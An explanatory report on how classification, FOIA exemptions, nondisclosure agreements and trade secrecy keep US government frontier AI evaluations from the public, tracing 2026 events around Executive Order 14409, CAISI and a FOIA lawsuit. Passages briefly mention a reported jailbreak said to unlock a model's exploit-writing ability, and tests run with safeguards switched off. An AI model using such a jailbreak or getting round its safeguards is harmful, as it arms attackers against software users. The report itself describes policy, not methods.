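# How classification and secrecy limit what the public can know about frontier AI risk

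## What makes an AI evaluation secret?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of their abilities could cause serious harm, for instance by helping a user break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, so developers and governments test for them. Developers publish only some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards. Governments publish less, and in the United States much of the official testing moved into classified or otherwise closed settings during 2026.

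Two American agencies do most of the relevant work. One is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. The other is the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and signals intelligence. The NSA gained a central role under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which asks developers to share certain new models with the government before release, as the law firm McDermott explained in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

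Formal secrecy law covers some of what these agencies learn, but much more stays hidden because of contracts, commercial interests and the testers' judgement. An outsider who wants to see a result has to know which of these is blocking access, because a remedy for one often doesn't work for another.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network. Its staff build the test items, perhaps twenty simulated networks with known weaknesses. They then try to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. They may switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse, give it hacking software, or let it attempt each network fifty times. The result is a score, such as eleven of the twenty networks breached. The agency compares the score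 with a threshold, the level at which it treats a model as dangerous, and somebody decides what to do, such as delay the release or ask for stronger safeguards.

An agency can publish any one part of an evaluation and withhold the others. It could announce that a model fell below the threshold without giving the threshold, or release the score but not the simulated networks used in the test. The reasons for withholding can also differ within a single test. The networks might be classified, while the elicitation method belongs to the developer and the memo recommending a decision is unclassified internal advice. Calling an evaluation secret is therefore imprecise without specifying which part is secret and on whose authority.

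### Classified information

The US government uses "classified" only for information that it has formally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see. Presidents, rather than Congress, have written almost all the classification rules, as Lauren Harper pointed out in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the order. It was still in force in August 2026, when the office's director, Michael Thomas, relied on it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. The office's later *ISOO Notices*, which run to November 4, don't mention a replacement.

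The three levels track the harm that an official expects from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Before marking anything, the official has to satisfy four conditions:

- The official holds original classification authority, meaning the power to decide that a piece of information needs protection in the first place.
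- The government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or had somebody produce it.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories. They include weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that relate to national security.
- The official reasonably expects a leak to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

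Most government tests of a model's skill at hacking or weapons work would easily fit one of those categories. The ownership condition limits the order's reach more. The government can classify the result of a test that CAISI or the NSA writes and runs, because the government produced it. A developer that tests its own model at its own expense owns the result, and no official can classify it under the order merely because it is alarming. A government contract can change that, because the order covers information that a company produces for the government.

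Few officials can make an original classification decision. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 across 19 agencies, 694 of them with authority up to Top Secret. The Department of Commerce's *Information Security and Classification Management* lists three in that department: the Secretary, the director for security and a deputy under secretary in the export control bureau. The head of CAISI is not among them. None of the three can classify information above Secret, a limit also set in the department's regulations (published on govinfo), so a Top Secret marking on a CAISI document must originate in another agency.

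Most classification is derivative. A person who copies or summarises classified material must carry its marking forward, and needs no original authority to do so. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, as Harper noted for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In AI testing, one official's decision, written into a classification guide, can settle the status of every later score sheet and briefing that reveals the same information. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the order's standards. A table comparing many models' unclassified scores might qualify.

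The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. On paper, then, an agency could not classify a test to hide its bad design, or to keep the result from helping one developer against its rivals. Enforcing this from outside is hard because the evidence of a bad motive is usually in the classified document itself. People who already hold the information lawfully can challenge its status, and the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify it. The office reported that its inspectors examined 161 classified documents in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. Most were faults of paperwork, such as a missing list of sources, and do not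 show that the contents should have been public.

In principle, classification has an end date. An official who cannot name an earlier date marks the information for release after ten years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. Exceptions include the identities of spies and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Ten years is a very long time in AI, and a leak does not end the restriction early.

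### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information falls under a different law. Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The current definition, in eCFR's *Title 10* (the online edition of the federal regulations on energy), covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

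Under Executive Order 13526, information is unclassified until an official classifies it. But new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified from the moment it exists, until the Energy Department's director of classification decides otherwise. A private person or company can produce Restricted Data without any connection to the government. In that case, under the rules in eCFR's *Title 10*, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether the information is Restricted Data, and cannot delegate the task. Restricted Data is not automatically declassified after a set period, and people with access to it may not confirm or correct what appears in the open literature.

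If an AI developer tested its own model on nuclear weapon design, the test questions or the model's answers could be Restricted Data, even if the developer had no government contract. Material from the same kind of test on pathogens or cyberattacks would not be presumed classified.

### Secrecy without classification

Government agencies withhold a great deal of information that is unclassified. When they do, nobody has to find that disclosure would damage national security, nobody signs the decision, and no release date is set, as would happen with classified information. Much of CAISI's own output may well fall into this category, because so few Commerce officials can classify anything.

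Some of this material is labeled Controlled Unclassified Information, a category separate from the three levels of classification. The label covers unclassified records, such as proprietary business information, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires staff to protect, and it comes with rules for storing and sharing them. An agency still needs a separate legal ground to refuse a public request for a labeled record.

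A nondisclosure agreement can keep an evaluation secret by contract. A developer may let outside evaluators test an unreleased model on condition that they publish nothing without the developer's consent, and a government agency may accept similar terms in return for early access. People who receive security clearances sign agreements with the government, and these can require them to submit later writing for review before publishing it.

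Trade secrecy protects information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it private. A developer could claim this protection for the details of a model's training or safeguards, or for the methods that draw out its best performance. Government staff cannot waive the protection on the developer's behalf. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses such information without legal authority commits a crime.

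Finally, evaluators sometimes withhold information by choice. A list of the questions on which a model helped with a pathogen might be useful to someone with bad intentions. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Evaluators also hold back test items because developers may end up training later models on published ones, and the test then measures memory. In these cases no law forbids publication, and outsiders have no formal way to contest the decision to withhold.

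### What a FOIA request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), found in govinfo's *Title 5*, is the main tool for getting government records. Anyone may request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, but the request must describe them well enough for staff to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and ordinarily up to ten more in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and can then sue in a federal district court. The judge reviews the refusal afresh and may inspect the documents in private, and the agency bears the burden of justifying its refusal.

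The Act applies to agencies, not companies, so the public cannot use it to get a developer's internal test results unless an agency has obtained a copy.

Agencies also often miss the deadlines. Adam Marshall, who litigates these requests for journalists, reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* in September 2026 that the backlog had reached a record in the previous fiscal year, when people filed 1.7 million requests. A simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average, and a developer may release a successor to a frontier model in that time.

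Agencies can refuse under nine exemptions, four of which matter most for AI evaluations.

Exemption 1 covers classified information. According to *Overview of Exemptions*, a page from the Treasury's alcohol and tobacco bureau (TTB), an executive order must authorise the secrecy, and the records must be "in fact properly classified" under that order. A marking alone is therefore not enough, and a requester can argue that an official ignored one of the four conditions for classification, which FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* also sets out. An agency may still classify a record after receiving a request for it, if a senior official directs the process document by document. It may also refuse to say whether a record exists when that fact is itself classified.

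FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. There are hundreds of such statutes, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*. Agencies use one of them, the Atomic Energy Act, to withhold Restricted Data. Another, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, protects information about the NSA's activities, including its records on AI testing, whether or not that information is classified.

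Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside sources. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Test data that a developer shares voluntarily under a confidentiality agreement comes close to that description.

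Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act protects internal communications that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit, including legal advice and the drafts and recommendations that precede a decision. A memo in which staff argue for a particular threshold would probably qualify. The threshold the agency adopts is much less likely to qualify, because the Act requires agencies to make the statements of policy they adopt available unless another exemption applies.

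If the case goes to court, the agency usually has to account for what it is withholding. The standard method is a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which describes each withheld document or passage and names the exemption that justifies withholding it. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* explains that the index lets a judge rule without reading the documents. Requesters can also learn things from it that the agency never announced, such as how many records exist and when officials wrote them. Agencies may submit sworn statements instead, if these are detailed enough. In a 2020 case the Justice Department submitted seven, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found them inadequate, mainly because most did not describe each withheld document closely enough to test the claim.

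National security cases are especially hard for requesters to win. Judges decide nearly all FOIA suits on written submissions, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 2*, and they presume that an agency's sworn statements are made in good faith. They also give "substantial weight" to the agency's explanation of why information is classified, reasoning that courts lack the expertise to second-guess it. A requester's opinion that disclosure would be harmless does not defeat a detailed statement from the agency. Requesters have a somewhat better chance of contesting the withholding of unclassified records, where the dispute is over commercial confidentiality or internal advice.

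### Who can lift each restriction

A member of the public can also request mandatory declassification review, which requires the agency that created classified information to reconsider its status. Information that originates with the sitting President's White House staff is exempt. An applicant who loses can appeal to an interagency panel, whose rulings only the President can overturn. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 pending appeals, over half of which were there because an agency had missed its deadlines, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. An agency head may also release properly classified information when the public interest outweighs the damage, but courts cannot review that decision. Congress makes the final decision in some other procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

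| Restriction | Who can lift it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | The official who classified it, a successor or supervisor, or another authorised official; the appeals panel; the President; a court, if the classification was improper | Request a declassification review, or use FOIA |
| Restricted Data | The Energy Department, jointly with the Defense Department for military uses of nuclear weapons | Propose declassification to the Energy Department |
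| Withheld but unclassified | The agency, unless another law forbids release; a court, if no exemption applies | Use FOIA, then appeal and sue |
| Nondisclosure agreement | The party that the agreement protects | Ask that party for consent |
| Trade secrecy | The owner, usually the developer | Ask the owner to publish; contest the claim under FOIA if an agency holds a copy |
| Evaluators' own caution | The evaluators | Ask them |

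## How did US testing of frontier models become closed to the public?

Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, requires a classified process for measuring a model's capability in cyber operations. Officials closed most other parts of US frontier model testing to the public by administrative decision. They told CAISI to stop issuing reports, kept private a letter that led to two Anthropic models being taken offline, and showed the rules for pre-release testing only to firms they had invited to the White House. CAISI had published less before 2026 than some accounts suggest.

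### What the government used to publish

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. In August 2024, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. They left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, so disclosing the results was optional from the start.

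In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart chose to publish two joint reports on pre-launch tests of American models. The November report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December report covered OpenAI's o1. NIST's list of the centre's publications, which runs to May 2026, shows no later report devoted to an American model.

NIST also did not publish the results of an exercise it helped run that autumn. In October 2024, at a security conference in Virginia, a few dozen researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and gaps in the government's guidance on testing. NIST staff finished a report near the end of the Biden administration, but WIRED revealed in August 2025 that the agency had not released it. Unnamed people told the magazine that NIST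 feared a clash with the incoming administration. Nobody had classified the report, so this is an early case of officials withholding unclassified findings.

President Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the institute became CAISI that June. Its next reports were all on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from Moonshot AI, followed in December.

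On May 1, 2026, CAISI published a third report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which is a good example of what the public could get from this work. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks, including two whose questions are not public, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The report gave the scores, the computing budget for each test and the statistical method, but withheld the questions from CAISI's own software benchmark. It also gave scores for American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, and DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32%.

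### More than 40 evaluations, at least five reports

Four days later CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that developers had not released. The figure, from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, counts completed evaluations whether or not they were published. Some later accounts mistook it for the number published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credits the centre with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

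By then the public could read at least five reports: the two joint reports of 2024, two on Chinese models in 2025, and the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is roughly one report for every eight evaluations. The ratio is imprecise because NIST did not explain what it counts as an evaluation, one report can cover several models, and testers may have examined the same model more than once. Even on a generous count, most of the work had gone unpublished before anyone told CAISI to stop.

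The May announcement also covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI could now test models from five leading developers before release, and developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

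NIST says the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which establishes only that CAISI may test models there. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further and reported that the models "will be tested" there. The permission matters because some questions are classified, such as those that draw on secret knowledge of weapons, and testers can put them to a model only on a network approved for such material. Running a test on that network does not make the score classified unless the score reveals something about the secret questions.

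Other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government that CAISI convenes. It began in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from these and other agencies may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly comment on the work through the taskforce. Officials outside the Commerce Department can therefore learn results that the public never sees. NIST's announcement includes no membership list and no reference to published output from the group.

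### What Executive Order 14409 made secret

Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 covers frontier models. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up a new system. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI.

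Clause (a) requires these agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the decision but must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The government shares its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

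Under clause (b), the same agencies must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also help choose the trusted partners, the organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days run up to the day the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the general public could wait longer. News reports often describe them instead as the period before release.

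Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

| Part of section 3 | Secrecy under the order | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Process for benchmarking cyber capabilities | Classified | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Comes out of the classified process | The NSA's director, after consultation |
| Assessments of models | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Ambiguous |
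| Terms of the voluntary framework | None stated | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers |
| Models that developers hand over | Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers |
| Names of trusted partners | None stated | The government and the developer together |

The ambiguity over assessments arises because the sentence that gives the NSA's director "such a determination" follows one that covers both the threshold and the sharing of results. In *CAISI Letter*, sent to the White House that June, US senator Budd (2026) took it to mean that the director also decides when to share. A researcher who wanted an assessment could not go to court over the point, because section 5 creates no rights enforceable against the government.

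Clause (a) covers only cyber capabilities, a narrower scope than talk of "classified AI testing" suggests. The order did not classify the results of tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen or a chemical weapon, or whether it deceives its users, though agencies may have other grounds for classifying them.

The choice of the NSA may matter as much as the word "classified", because a 1959 statute lets the agency withhold even unclassified information about its activities from FOIA requests. Commerce would not have had that protection if the President had given it the threshold instead.

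### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were reportedly concerned that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within the government.

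Executive Order 14409 did not require this instruction. The order does not deal with biology, and CAISI's reports were not part of the new benchmarking process, which did not yet exist. The instruction was an administrative decision that coincided with the order's signing, and no official text of it is public. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. Some officials apparently objected that the order was giving a new group the work CAISI already did.

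The pause had exceptions. On July 17 CAISI published a report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) summarizes. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published on July 23 and updated on August 12, covers a newer model from Moonshot AI.

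Both reports contain results on hacking, the subject of the classified process, and include scores for American models. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a test that gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets toward turning each one into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

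The joint report also includes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

These publications suggest that officials don't consider every cyber score for an American model too dangerous to release, since they released detailed figures for Mythos Preview, a model from the family whose abilities had reportedly prompted the pause. The most likely explanation is that the instruction was aimed at reports on American models, or that officials approved exceptions for reports on Chinese ones. Outsiders can't tell which without the text of the instruction. In practice, the public learns how CAISI rates an American model when CAISI needs a comparison for a Chinese one.

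### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

Three days after the Journal's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on grounds that the government did not publish. Fable 5 was a version with additional safeguards that the company had released to the public that week. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

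According to press reports, a US company had warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak allegedly unlocked the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models shared them. Independent specialists might have helped settle this factual dispute, but the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon afterwards. At first, the public also had to infer the legal basis.

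By the end of June lawyers could describe the letter, and the law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in it. One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought both were questionable. Commerce had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and the government had never before used such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

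The secrecy of this letter doesn't come from Executive Order 14409 either. Lawyers call it an "is-informed" letter, because it informs a company that it needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, and it doesn't publish them. This probably does little harm to outsiders when a letter concerns one exporter and one suspicious buyer. This letter withdrew two products from all their users, but Commerce followed its usual practice and kept it private. Clause (c) of the executive order, which gives an assurance about licences, didn't prevent this because it limits only what section 3 authorises, and Lutnick relied on other law.

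On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The list, reportedly of about 100 organisations, is not public. A hospital or water company left off the list could not find out which of its peers had the model or how to qualify for it. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* also covers this release.

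Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and it restored the model worldwide the next day. According to the newsletter, the jailbreak had been dealt with by then.

Commerce could have used a more public method. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could define the technical features that worried it and list them in the export rules' holding category for new technologies. Every developer would then have known which features were covered.

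### A framework for invited firms

The 60-day deadline passed on August 1. On August 3, the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The President had ordered a classified benchmarking process but had not ordered that the framework be classified, and his staff withheld it by administrative decision.

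The next day, officials presented the framework to invited companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration had no plan to release the text (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Firms without an invitation still did not know what it said. The White House gave no reason when Semafor asked for one. Officials had told the companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

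Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly through people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop*. By their account, a covered frontier model must be closed-source (its developer does not let others download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several agencies take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions.

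If this account is right, the framework departs from the order. Clause (a) bases the definition on a threshold of cyber capability and does not exempt open models. A Chinese or American open-weight model could exceed that threshold and still fall outside the framework. The reason may be practical, since the government can't restrict access to a model that anyone can already download. But that would not explain leaving out an open-weight model before its release, when a review could still make a difference. Nolan observed that the exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

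The second-hand accounts also leave unclear which employees the framework would restrict. Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would limit companies' internal use of their unreleased models for up to a month. The phrase could also refer to government employees, and the actual text would probably settle which is meant.

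Several groups had a direct interest in the framework and no access to it:

- **Smaller developers** could not tell whether their models might be covered, or how to volunteer one. Semafor reported concern in the industry that such firms would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them.
- **Developers of open-weight models** feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with an apparent government seal of approval. Some were unsure whether they could submit a model at all.
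- **Allied governments** did not know whether they could become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the UK did not respond.
- **Researchers and the public** had no way to judge whether a review was demanding or a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, argued: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

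Some people who usually want less regulation also opposed the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. Thierer worries about power over companies, while the nonprofit worries about danger to the public, but both would need the arrangement's text to make their case properly. Outsiders have since sued under FOIA.

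### CAISI since the summer

CAISI had little stable leadership during these months. One director was hired and fired within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

Some of the centre's work reached the public through a company. On October 28 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI under a research agreement dating from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a compound. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about two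 thirds correctly. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train on it.

Scale says the government chose chemistry as the subject. But DualChem is only one benchmark, and a company's summary of 30 models cannot replace the government's judgement of a particular model before its release.

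In the fullest recent account of the centre, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The halt was not complete, since CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but no later CAISI report on a model is known. Members of Congress have questioned the halt since at least June, when Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

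The AP also reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Critics fear that political staff could soften or alter findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, but the halt on publication makes the critics' fear harder to test, because readers can't tell whether somebody has changed the testers' report if they never see it.

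CAISI's formal duties still include work it could publish. The tasks listed on its web page under the new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page's news section lists only the July assessment of GLM-5.2.

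## What happened when outsiders asked to see the rules?

On August 7, 2026, three days after officials presented the voluntary framework to invited companies, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested a copy under FOIA. Twelve weeks later, the government refused to release any pages. It also claimed Exemption 1, which covers classified information, although a White House official had apparently called the text unclassified in August. The lawsuit over these records, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, is the best test so far of whether an outsider can obtain the framework through the courts.

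### The request and the lawsuit

The group sent nearly identical requests to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export control bureau and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It did not send one to the NSA, which could have relied on its own 1959 secrecy statute.

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers six kinds of record. Three concern the framework: its complete text, records identifying the companies that had joined it or that officials had considered for it, and records identifying its legal authority. The other three concern GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. The group also asked for expedited processing, which the law offers to requesters whose main work is informing the public and who can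 show urgency.

An agency has ten days to decide whether to expedite a request. Only ONCD gave a substantive reply in that time, saying it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". OSTP replied that the group had to submit the request a different way, so the group sent it again on August 25. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not acknowledge the request within the ten days.

The group sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order to prevent harm that a final judgment would come too late to repair. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by September 15 and either produce the records or justify withholding them by September 30. Its lawyers conceded that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases, but judges have granted them when records would soon lose their value, for example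 before the end of a census. The lawyers argued that each time a new frontier model went through the review, the rules were used again before anyone outside could examine them.

Several people gave sworn statements about how the secrecy was harming them, among them a California state senator and the head of a technology policy website. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems, stated that investors can price even burdensome rules, but not unknowable ones. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company that lost access to two Anthropic models in June. He could not find out whether his competitors were among the trusted partners, or how to apply. These statements support the claim of urgency, but they don't help show that the records fall outside FOIA's exemptions, which determines whether anyone gets to read them.

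### Was the framework unclassified?

On that question the group relied mainly on the text of Executive Order 14409, which classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The lawyers also cited the official who told Axios in August that the White House would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy sought what it called the "procedural and contractual architecture": the terms of participation, the identities of the participants, and the criteria for granting or refusing access to models. Its request expressly excluded anything classified, including the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered frontier model.

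Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". That September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

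The group reads the order correctly, but its reading shows only that the President did not order officials to classify the framework. An official with classification authority could still have classified it under the general rules in Executive Order 13526 if the contents met that order's four conditions.

### The September production

OSTP quickly produced its first records, 132 pages by September 15, and the group shared them with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Officials had redacted nearly everything. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of page after page of grey boxes. Marcus could make out little more than that Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

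In a joint status report that day, the group narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- the documents identifying trusted partners under the framework
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

The group thus dropped its broader request for records on every company that had joined either programme or that officials had considered. In return, it could expect a faster answer about a small set of documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

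### Thirty records, all withheld

ONCD replied by letter for all four defendants on October 30. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full, saying it could not reasonably separate any releasable part from the rest. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index of withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of both.

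| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 (internal advice) |
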